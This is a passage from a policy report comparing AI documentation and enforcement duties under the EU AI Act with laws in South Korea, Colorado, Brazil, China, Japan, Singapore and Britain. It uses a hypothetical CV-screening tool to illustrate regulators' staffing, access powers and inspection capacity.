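| Google | 41 | Yes |
| Amazon | 39 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No |
| Meta | 31 | No |
| Alibaba | 26 | No |
| Mistral | 18 | Yes |
| Midjourney | 14 | No |
| xAI | 14 | Safety chapter only |

The index's average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop comes from harder indicators and a different group of companies, but Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The seven companies that signed the whole Code average 49, against about 31 for the other six. Without IBM the signatories' average is 42, so IBM accounts for much of the difference. A low score does not mean that a company is breaking the Code, because the index measures what customers, journalists and researchers can find out, and most of the Code's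 documents go to the AI Office in confidence.

Developers disclose even less about agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, published in February 2026) covers 30 widely used agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and only four agents had a safety report specific to them. Some developers have probably tested the underlying model, but a model that is harmless in a chat window may behave differently when it can use a browser and a company's email.

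The frameworks also score poorly. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied each competitor's best practice would reach 52%, so companies could improve considerably without new science. Most did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since nuclear engineers have decades of failure data and AI developers have very little. But the criteria assess written plans, and even without such data a company can write down when it would pause.

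CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices".

### Whether companies should set their own limits

Critics object that a company that sets its own threshold can move it when a profitable model gets too close. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company argued that stopping would not make anyone safer while its competitors carried on. That may be true, but it means these limits were weakest under competitive pressure, when people most needed them.

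Supporters reply that a published promise gives a regulator something to enforce. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its framework faced only some bad publicity, whereas California's attorney general can now seek a penalty. In an early dispute in February 2026, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nobody could have made the accusation if the framework had been secret. But penalizing companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to make vague ones, and in California a company may change its framework as long as it publishes the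 new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The European rules can deal better with weak thresholds because Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risk regardless of what their own frameworks contain. If the competitor in the cyberattack example sets its second tier at 20 networks, the Commission can decide that the number is too high, test the model itself and order stronger safeguards. California's attorney general can ask only whether the company did what it promised. However, the Commission still has to use its power, and it gets most of its information from the companies. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

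Regulators could make the system stricter without fixing every threshold. For example, they could require all developers to run the same cyberattack test and publish how many networks their models took over. Each company could still choose its tiers, but customers and competitors would see when two equally capable models had different safeguards. The AI Office can already make this comparison from the model reports, but only in part, because companies choose many of their own tests, and nine networks in one company's test may be easier to take over than three in another's.

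## How other countries' obligations compare with the EU's

South Korea's AI law has applied since January 2026, nearly two years before the EU's duties for listed high-risk uses begin. Colorado's law starts in January 2027. A company that complied with either law would still lack much of the technical file the EU requires. In the table below, the EU column covers only high-risk systems. Japan and Singapore share a column because both rely mainly on guidance. Britain and Australia also rely mainly on guidance.

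| | EU | South Korea | Colorado | Brazil (Senate bill) | China | Japan and Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Listed use or regulated product | Listed use that could seriously affect life, safety or rights | Output that materially influences a decision on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | High-risk use | Public service able to influence opinion | None |
| **Who documents** | Provider, and deployer for some records | Companies that supply AI or services using it | Developer and deployer | Developer and deployer | Service provider | Whoever follows the guidance |
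| **Risk process** | Throughout the system's life | Risk-management plan | None | Testing and governance measures | Security assessment with set tests | Recommended |
| **Impact assessment** | Some deployers | Encouraged | None | Required | Under privacy law, for automated decisions | Recommended |
| **Retention** | 10 years, logs at least 6 months | 5 years | 3 years | No general period | 3 years for the privacy assessment | None |
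| **Regulator's access** | Registration before sale, file on request | Documents and inspections on demand | During an investigation | On request | Filing before launch | Japan can investigate and advise |
| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 30 million won (about $20,000) | $20,000 per violation | R$50 million or 2% of Brazilian turnover | Suspension, and fines under several laws | None |
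| **Date of effect** | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026, with fines suspended until January 2027 | January 2027 | None until enacted | 2022 for algorithms, 2023 for generative AI | Japan's law 2025, Singapore's first framework 2019 |

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act lists about ten areas, including energy, medical devices, hiring, loans and the assessment of school pupils. AI in one of these areas is "high-impact" if it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A supplier must check whether its system is high-impact before supplying it, and can ask the science ministry for confirmation, as the lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*.

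Korean law requires the supplier of a high-impact system to carry out a risk-management plan, protect users and put a person in charge of oversight. As far as is technically possible, the supplier must also be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and give an overview of the training data. For five years, it must keep documents showing that it took these measures, and it must publish the main points except for trade secrets. A rejected applicant can therefore read a summary of the supplier's risk plan, whereas the EU file goes only to authorities and notified bodies. But Korean law has nothing as detailed as Annex IV, so two suppliers could keep very different files and both comply.

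Suppliers of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, have separate safety duties.

The penalties are weak. If a company has no risk-management plan, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it up to 30 million won only if it ignores the order. The ministry can fine a company without a prior order for failing to tell people that a product uses AI.

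The ministry suspended fines for the first year. The Electronic Times reported on 8 December 2026 that this period ends in January 2027 and that the Korea Enterprises Federation has asked for an extension because the government has not settled the detailed criteria. Companies do seem confused, as 212 of the 461 online queries the ministry's help desk had received by September concerned transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content (조, 2026, in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). But confusion over labels is a poor reason to suspend fines for companies that ignore an order about a dangerous system.

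The law is likely to change again. According to the Electronic Times, a study group set up by the ministry has drafted a reform that would tidy up the terminology and keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum. Members of parliament proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August, one of which would add AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact list (안, 2026, in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The EU already lists such systems as high-risk.

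### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The 2024 law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law on 14 May 2026. It omits the duty of care, mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, notes that developers also no longer have to report newly discovered discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days.

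Most of the remaining duties concern information. A developer must give each deployer:

- a statement of intended uses and known harmful uses
- the categories of data used for training, as far as it knows them
- known limitations and risks
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review

The deployer must tell people that it uses the tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain what part the tool played and how the person can correct wrong data or ask for a human review. It must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

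Suppose the firm that makes the CV-screening tool sells it to a supermarket chain in Denver, and the tool gives an applicant 41 points out of 100. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the chain to tell her the score and the personal data behind it if the score was a main reason for rejecting her. The chain could not just write that she did not meet its internal standards. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act would let her ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not expressly entitle her to the score.

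The law covers a tool only if its output "materially influences" a decision. Under the revised draft of 6 October, the attorney general would presume material influence whenever the decision-maker had looked at an output about the applicant and the decision matched it. The deployer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information.

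The US Chamber of Commerce objects that this confuses correlation with causation (Crenshaw, 2026, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It has a point, because the CV tool in the sample file sorted 86% of applicants correctly, so even a recruiter who ignored the scores would usually agree with them. But the employer can record what its recruiters read, while an applicant has no way to find out, so it seems fair to make the employer prove what they read.

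California's rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, have a much higher threshold. They apply only when the technology substantially replaces a human decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they would not cover the CV tool if a recruiter understands the score, reviews the other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general considers it fixable, but deliberate or repeat offenders can lose that chance. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, and each affected consumer counts as a separate violation under Colorado's consumer law. If the supermarket chain failed to explain 500 rejections,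 it could in theory owe $10 million.

A penalty of that size is unlikely at first. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and the legislature provided $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the first budget year. The office must adopt final rules by 1 January, the day the duties begin, so companies will have little time to study them.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

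The Trump administration regards state laws like Colorado's as an obstacle to the AI industry. A budget bill would have banned the enforcement of such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and by June 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding the states' AI laws (Braidwood, 2026, in *Colorado’s AI Act was repealed and replaced by SB 26-189*).

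Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the federal efforts and the EU's delay among the concerns that led Colorado to set up the committee behind the narrower law.

A lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed over the 2024 law in April 2026 could also delay the new duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because of the suit. The suspension is a weak basis for expecting a delay, because the new law cannot be enforced until January anyway, and the October draft rules kept that date. On 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the start for both Colorado and California.

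### Brazil and China

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies must also approve it. The Senate's text is the closest of these regimes to the EU's. It would require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to document how the systems work, test them and take measures against bias.

The bill would require impact assessments more widely than the AI Act, which limits them mainly to public bodies and a few financial uses. It would cover a supermarket chain that ranked job applicants, for example. A court could also shift the burden of proof to the company if the way the system works made it excessively hard for a victim to prove a case, and a company without good records would then struggle to defend itself.

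China mainly regulates the content that AI delivers to the public. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, providers of public services such as chatbots must also file details and complete a security assessment. In practice, the filing works like a licence, because officials examine and test a chatbot before they add it to the list of approved services.

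Unlike the EU, China sets numerical pass marks for developers' tests of their models. A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The developer tests the model on 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

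These numbers make compliance easy to check, but the standard is not neutral. Unacceptable answers include those that threaten state power, conflict with "core socialist values", discriminate, or breach privacy. A model could meet the standard and still rank job applicants unfairly.

The CV tool would probably need no filing in China, since employers would use it internally. However, the Personal Information Protection Law requires employers to assess the effects on applicants before using their data for automated decisions, and to keep the assessment for at least three years.

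### Japan and Singapore

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force in September 2025. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then give advice. It sets no fines. The practical recommendations are in the government's AI Guidelines for Business, which cover risk assessment, records and information for users.

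Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, followed by versions for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents in January 2026. It also offers companies AI Verify, free software that tests for properties such as fairness and robustness and produces a report with no pass mark.

Guidance is easy to update, and Singapore issued advice on AI agents well before most legislatures had discussed them. Large customers can also make guidance binding by writing it into contracts. But it is least useful against a company that has something to hide. Japan's AI law, for example, does not require the developer of a hiring tool to keep test results that an official could examine when investigating a complaint.

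### Before the sale or on request

The EU and China both require developers to complete their compliance work before release, but only China's regulator routinely reviews it in advance. An EU provider must prepare the whole file before release but hands it over only if asked. Colorado doesn't require developers to prepare a file for the regulator. They give information to their customers, and the attorney general sees their records only if there is an investigation.

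The timing affects what an investigator can learn. Suppose the CV firm sells version 2.1 in March and a regulator asks about it two years later, after eight retrainings. The EU file should contain signed test results from before the sale. Colorado requires the firm to keep version numbers, change records and copies of update notices for three years. Those records would show what the firm told its customers, but not necessarily how often the tool was wrong.

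Colorado's wording can make testing risky, because developers must disclose *known* limitations but don't have to look for any. The CV firm would have to tell the Denver chain about the 25% error rate it measured for applicants with career gaps, while a competitor that never ran the test would have nothing to disclose. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the attorney general's office asked during its consultation whether developers should have to disclose their tests and results. The August draft did not require it.

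### Builders, users and companies that are both

The obligations of a bank that builds its own system to assess loan applications depend on how each law defines the bank's role. Under the AI Act, the bank is both provider and deployer because it puts the system into service for its own use, so it must produce the full technical file. In Colorado, the bank is not a developer, because the law exempts systems that a company builds for internal use and does not supply to others. It is still a deployer and must explain refusals to its customers.

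In South Korea, the bank might have neither set of duties. The law applies to businesses that provide AI or products and services based on it, and the bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses AI internally. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed out this gap at a seminar in November and called for clearer definitions (김, 2026, in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The Federation of Korean Industries, by contrast, complained in October that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI offered to customers, according to the Busan Ilbo, and asked for 19 changes to the law. Borrowers need the gap closed because a refusal harms them equally no matter who built the system.

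Colorado's law is unusually clear about who pays when a tool discriminates. Courts divide liability according to each company's fault, and a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to. Contract terms that shift a company's own liability for discrimination to the other party are void. However, a developer that met its documentation duties can still use a contract to protect itself against uses it never intended. The CV firm therefore could not use its standard terms to make the supermarket chain pay for a bias that the firm built into the tool.

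### A prescribed file or reasonable care

Colorado's repealed law would have tested an alternative to the EU's approach by letting companies choose how to manage their risks while giving them a strong reason to document what they did. Companies would have had to take reasonable care, and those that followed the law's documentation rules would have been presumed to have done so. A company that discovered and fixed a violation would also have had a defence if it followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

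That approach suits a field in which good practice changes every few months. A court could have found in 2027 that a careful developer tests how a hiring tool treats career gaps, without anyone amending an annex. But a small firm would not have known how much testing was enough until a dispute reached court, and by then the tool might have rejected thousands of people. By contrast, an EU inspector can see immediately if part 5 of a file is missing.

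Colorado now imposes no general duty of care for AI and does not require companies to prepare a prescribed file for the regulator. Complying with the 2026 law is not a defence to a discrimination claim, but good test records may help a company show that it was less to blame than its business partner.

### Whether one file can serve several countries

Companies that sell in many countries would like to document a system once. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has called for international standards as a common basis for regulation (심, 2026, in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). Several public bodies have published crosswalks, tables that match the requirements of one framework with those of another. NIST and Singapore's media regulator matched the NIST framework with AI Verify in 2023, and Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST compared their countries' guidance in 2024.

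These crosswalks mostly connect voluntary frameworks. In January 2023, NIST also published a comparison that included the EU's AI Act, but it used the proposed text, which legislators later changed considerably. The CV firm can use a crosswalk to learn that two frameworks both call for bias testing, but not to learn whether 25 applicants with disabilities are enough for the test or who is entitled to see the result.

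The table below applies the same method to the sample file, based on the text of the Colorado and South Korean laws.

| Part of the CV tool's EU file | Use in Colorado | Use in South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and excluded uses | Yes, with the decisions it is unsuitable for | Yes, for the high-impact check |
| Training data | Yes, as a shorter list of categories | Yes, as an outline |
| Error rates by group | Yes, as known limitations | Yes, as evidence for the risk plan |
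| Risk-management system | Not required, but useful in a lawsuit | Yes, as the core of the risk plan |
| Changes and versions | Yes, for update notices and records | Yes, as supporting records |
| Instructions for use | Yes, with guidance on explaining a score | Yes, for oversight and explanations |
| EU declaration of conformity | No | No |
| **Still missing** | Notices to applicants, reasons for each rejection, a review process | User-protection plan, notice that the product uses AI, published summary |

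Most of the evidence can be reused across jurisdictions. A firm that starts with the EU file will have less to add than one that starts with Colorado's requirements, which may never have measured error rates by group or described its risk management. Keeping everything for ten years would also satisfy the shorter retention periods elsewhere.

The firm still can't send the same document to everyone. The EU file contains details that the firm would not want every American customer to read, and the Korean summary has to be public. If an applicant sued in Colorado, her lawyers could probably also demand the file's group test results and use the firm's own figure of 25% against it in court.

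The software itself may also need to change. The EU file shows how often the tool is wrong across 2,000 CVs, but the Denver chain has to explain why one applicant got 41 points. If the tool cannot produce a reason for an individual score, better documentation will not provide one. For three years after each decision, the chain must also keep the records it needs to show compliance. If the tool deletes its logs after six months, the EU minimum, the chain could be unable to prove what it did.

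## What regulators need to check compliance

In its sample file, the CV firm recorded that its tool missed 25% of qualified applicants with a career gap. A dishonest competitor could write 5% instead, and for most listed uses nobody outside the company would check the figure before the sale. The EU relies on inspectors to find false figures afterwards. The table shows what inspectors would need in order to check the CV tool.

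| Part of capacity | What the inspector needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and skills | A statistician who can question the error rates, and a lawyer who knows discrimination law | The authority checks that the file is complete, not that it is true |
| Money | Salaries that keep those people, and a budget for court cases | Specialists leave for the companies they inspect |
| Testing tools | CVs the firm has never seen, and a secure computer on which to run the tool | The authority has to accept the firm's own results |
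| Legal access | The right to see the file and the training data, and to query the tool | The firm chooses what to show |
| Coordination | Contact with equality bodies and with authorities in other countries | Five authorities each receive one complaint about the same fault, and none sees a pattern |

Testing takes a lot of work. In the firm's own test, a quarter of the applicants were qualified. At that rate, an inspector who wanted 300 qualified people with career gaps would need about 1,200 CVs with gaps. If two recruiters each spent five minutes on every CV, the review would take 200 hours. A quicker test is to submit the same CV twice, once with a career gap added, and compare the scores. This shows whether the gap lowers the score, but not how many suitable people lose an interview.

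The number of staff determines how often an authority can inspect systems. Suppose an authority has ten inspectors, and each can spend 100 days a year on planned inspections after dealing with complaints, incident reports and court cases. If an inspection takes 40 days of work, the authority completes 25 a year. With 1,000 high-risk systems on its market, it would inspect each one about once every 40 years, but providers have to keep their files for only ten years.

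The CV firm's maximum fine is €120,000. With a 2.5% chance of inspection each year, its expected fine is at most €3,000 a year, probably much less than a quality system would cost. Authorities can raise the chance of inspection for systems that attract complaints or affect many people by prioritizing them. Cutting each inspection to 20 days would also add as many inspections as hiring ten more inspectors.

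### What Article 70 demands

Article 70 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 70*) requires each member state to give its authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. The authorities must have enough staff permanently available, so they cannot rely solely on consultants hired case by case. The staff must have an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, and know the relevant standards and laws.

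Member states must review these needs every year. By 2 August 2025, and every two years after that, they must also report to the Commission on their authorities' funding and staff and assess whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state and can make recommendations. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the duties for listed uses begin, so governments will have little time to recruit if the reports show a shortage.

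Article 70 does not define "adequate" resources by staff numbers or funding, and the government that sets an authority's budget also judges whether it is enough. The European Commission's letter requesting the first reports, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), contained detailed questions about each authority's legal basis and powers, but only one sentence about the resources report and no common format for it. One country could therefore count everyone at its telecoms regulator, while another could count only the people who work on AI. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish the reports, so outsiders may not be able to check them.

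Experience with data protection law suggests that requiring governments to give regulators enough resources does not guarantee that they will. Since 2018, the GDPR has required member states to give their data protection authorities the necessary staff and money. In a 2024 report based on interviews with staff at those authorities, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that a lack of resources still hampered their work.

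### Access to documents, data and source code

Article 74, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, gives market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their work. They can ask for remote access, for instance through a software interface, so an inspector could search the CV firm's 60,000 training CVs for career gaps without visiting its office.

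Source code is harder to get. An authority must give reasons for its request and must need the code to assess whether the system complies. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Companies wanted limits of this kind because code is easy to copy and a leak could destroy a small firm's main asset. Officials must keep what they see confidential, but their systems can still be hacked.

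For most AI systems, the restriction is less of an obstacle than it seems. The CV tool's code might show that the firm deleted names before training, but the tool's treatment of career gaps comes from patterns it learned from data, so the inspector would learn more by running test CVs through it. Code matters more if the firm has written a rule by hand, such as one that deducts ten points for a gap of over a year. The conditions could still help an uncooperative provider, which might offer one more data set each time the authority asked for code and argue that other checks were still possible.

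Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. If the documents are not enough to determine whether a system has broken rights law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. All 27 member states had named their rights bodies by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, but a rights body in a country without a market surveillance authority cannot make these requests. It can still use any powers it has under other laws.

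### Systems that moved to the AI Office

The Digital Omnibus put the AI Office in sole charge of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model, where the system and model come from the same corporate group. It did the same for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. National authorities remain in charge of some systems built on a group's own model, namely those used in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and those provided by police, border authorities and, in some cases, financial institutions.

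The CV firm uses another company's language model, so the firm's national authority supervises it. If the model's supplier launched its own CV tool, the AI Office would supervise the supplier, even if the two tools were nearly identical. The council's national authority would supervise the council whichever tool it bought, because the AI Office supervises deployers only when they belong to the provider's group.

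A national authority that suspects a fault in the supplier's tool must ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. In that time, the council in the example would screen another 3,300 applicants. Centralising investigations still makes sense for products that a few global companies sell in every member state, because 27 authorities might otherwise each investigate the same chatbot and reach different conclusions.

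Article 75a gives the AI Office strong powers over these systems. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, its officials can:

- enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff
- seal rooms and files during an inspection
- order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it
- require a company to preserve data and documents
- appoint outside experts and auditors

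A national judge may have to authorise a visit, but can check only whether the visit is arbitrary or excessive, not whether the investigation is necessary. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Commission can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million for a company with annual turnover of €10 billion.

The right of entry applies only within the EU. Officials could search an American developer's sales office in Dublin but not the San Francisco laboratory where engineers trained the model, so they would depend on remote access and on what the company handed over. The AI Office also has only five years to act after an infringement ends, half as long as providers must keep their files.

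The AI Office can recover the full cost of its supervision, including staff time, but only where it finds that a company broke the rules. If it carries out ten inspections at €50,000 each and three uncover violations, it can recover €150,000 and must cover the other €350,000 from its budget. Fines go to the EU's general budget, so a large penalty would not pay for more inspectors. This removes a financial incentive to impose fines, but it leaves routine checks that find no violations dependent on funding that politicians approve.

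### How many countries are ready

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, noted that by March 2026 the Commission's list of single contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. A contact point is the market surveillance authority that deals with the AI Office and other countries' authorities on its government's behalf. In April, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed eight, with those in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain marked as awaiting a final national decision.

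The Commission's April list understates progress a little. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that approves notified bodies. The nine included Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which were not on the April list. Another 12 had draft laws or announcements, or had only one of the two authorities in place. The remaining six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated neither, more than ten months after the deadline.

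The count does not measure readiness, because a government can name an authority in a decree without giving it any staff. Independence is also uncertain. Article 70 requires authorities to work impartially, but Hungary designated its minister for enterprise development as the market surveillance authority, so an official who found a fault in a ministry's AI system would be working for a member of the same government.

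Cullen International (2026), a research firm that tracks regulation, found in April that nine of the 19 countries it surveyed had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. These bodies employ engineers and know how to deal with large technology companies. They have less reason to know how a career gap relates to disability discrimination, which is the main issue in the CV case.

### Staff and money

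Before enforcement began, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, where most had technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures to a Polish member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36 people in late July.

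The Commission has been trying to hire more staff. In November 2025 the AI Office planned to add 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out new systems under supervision (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced 38 additional staff (McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Yet in late September the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit (reported in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The new recruits may have joined other units, or some may not have started work.

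The safety code's drafters assumed that the strictest duties for advanced models would cover at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, forty people would be fewer than three per company, and they also have to write guidance and prepare tests. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Buying tests is quicker than recruiting, but the AI Office still needs people who can judge whether a contractor's tests are good.

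Regulators face obstacles to recruitment besides money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes a source who says it is hard to find specialists who hold European citizenship and are willing to move to Brussels. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reported about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. Its larger staff does not make it a stronger regulator, because it has no power to order a company to hand over a model or correct a fault.

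Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, also blamed the Commission's working methods, which he thought did not suit a technology that changes so fast. More staff would do little to address that criticism if each decision still had to pass through several layers of approval.

The 2026 amendments require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the annual budget negotiations still determine what it gets.

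National budgets are hard to compare because most authorities also have other work. In 2022, the Dutch government decided to give its Data Protection Authority €1 million in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026, to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. If each specialist costs €120,000 a year with overheads, €3.6 million pays for 30 people and leaves nothing for testing or court cases. This money was for only one of the ten Dutch authorities that would supervise AI under the April 2026 draft law.

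### Borrowing experts

An authority without enough specialists can get help from a scientific panel of independent experts. Article 68 sets up the panel, and Article 69 lets member states call on its experts for help with enforcement. The Commission selects the members, and its rules allow up to 60. States may have to pay for the experts' time, at the same rate as the Commission since the 2026 amendments. A small country with one difficult case could hire a specialist in language models for a month.

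The panel cannot replace permanent staff. Its sixty experts amount to about two per member state, and their main task is to help the AI Office with general-purpose models, including by warning it of systemic risks. An authority also needs staff who can recognise a suspicious file before it can decide which expert to call.

The AI Office can also use staff from national authorities. It may appoint their investigators with the authority's agreement, or ask the authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf. This would be useful if a company's European office was in a country with a well-staffed regulator, but a country that has not yet hired its own inspectors cannot provide any.

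### Britain's attempt to build capacity without an AI law

Before its 2023 white paper gave existing regulators the main role in overseeing AI, Britain had begun studying what they would need. In 2022 the government's Office for AI commissioned The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, for which researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and sectors about how ready their organisations were to supervise AI in their fields and to use it in their own work.

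The researchers found significant gaps in the regulatory system as a whole, in individual organisations, and among the people taking part. Many regulators were at an early stage. They lacked knowledge and skills, coordinated too little with one another, struggled to attract and keep specialists, and had limited money. The existing forums for cooperation covered only part of the regulatory system and had no secure funding.

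The Alan Turing Institute proposed a shared hub that regulators could join voluntarily. It would train staff, map risks and gaps in the rules, build tools and let regulators share specialists. A small regulator could then use a testing tool that it could not afford to develop. The researchers wanted a politically independent centre of excellence in AI to host the hub, which describes the Turing Institute itself. The interviewees also stood to gain from a finding that regulators needed more help, but they were admitting their own lack of expertise, which organisations are usually reluctant to do.

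The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, argued in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that better-trained regulators would not be enough. Large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator clearly responsible for AI. The institute recommended a legal duty on regulators to take account of the white paper's principles, more funding, a common set of powers, and a possible AI ombudsman to help people who had been harmed. Its argument is convincing for the CV tool. A hub could train officials to test the tool, but they would still need a legal right to demand the training data.

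In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools, and nearly nine times as much for research centres. If a dozen regulators shared the £10 million equally, each would receive about £830,000, enough to employ eight specialists for a year at £100,000 each. In May the House of Commons science committee judged the sum clearly insufficient. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, pointed out that its entire budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016.

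The government placed a coordinating team inside its own technology department instead of setting up the hub that the Turing researchers had designed. The regulators for data protection, communications, competition and financial conduct ran a one-year advice service for companies with AI products. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 again recommended funding regulators to build AI expertise, but also recommended that they publish how they had supported innovation and growth. Advising companies and speeding up approvals may be worthwhile, but a rejected job applicant cannot learn from either whether a hiring tool works.

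Existing regulators can uncover some problems using the powers they already have. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published the results of its audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. It made almost 300 recommendations and found that some tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. The audits were voluntary, so they probably missed the companies with the most to hide.

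### Central, sectoral or pooled expertise

Governments can concentrate AI supervision in one authority, divide it among existing regulators, or let those regulators share a team of specialists. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) classed 67% of 30 European countries as using a divided model and 26.7% as centralised, with the rest undecided. These shares are rough because many countries mix the two models. The paper counts the Netherlands as centralised, for example, although the Dutch draft law names ten sectoral authorities.

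Cyprus made its communications commissioner responsible for almost everything. A central authority can build one set of tests and interpret the rules consistently. If a country can recruit only 20 people who know how to test AI, putting them in one office lets them check one another's work and cover for a colleague who leaves. But they may know little about how a hospital or a bank operates, and a medical device maker could receive separate visits from the AI authority and the medicines regulator.

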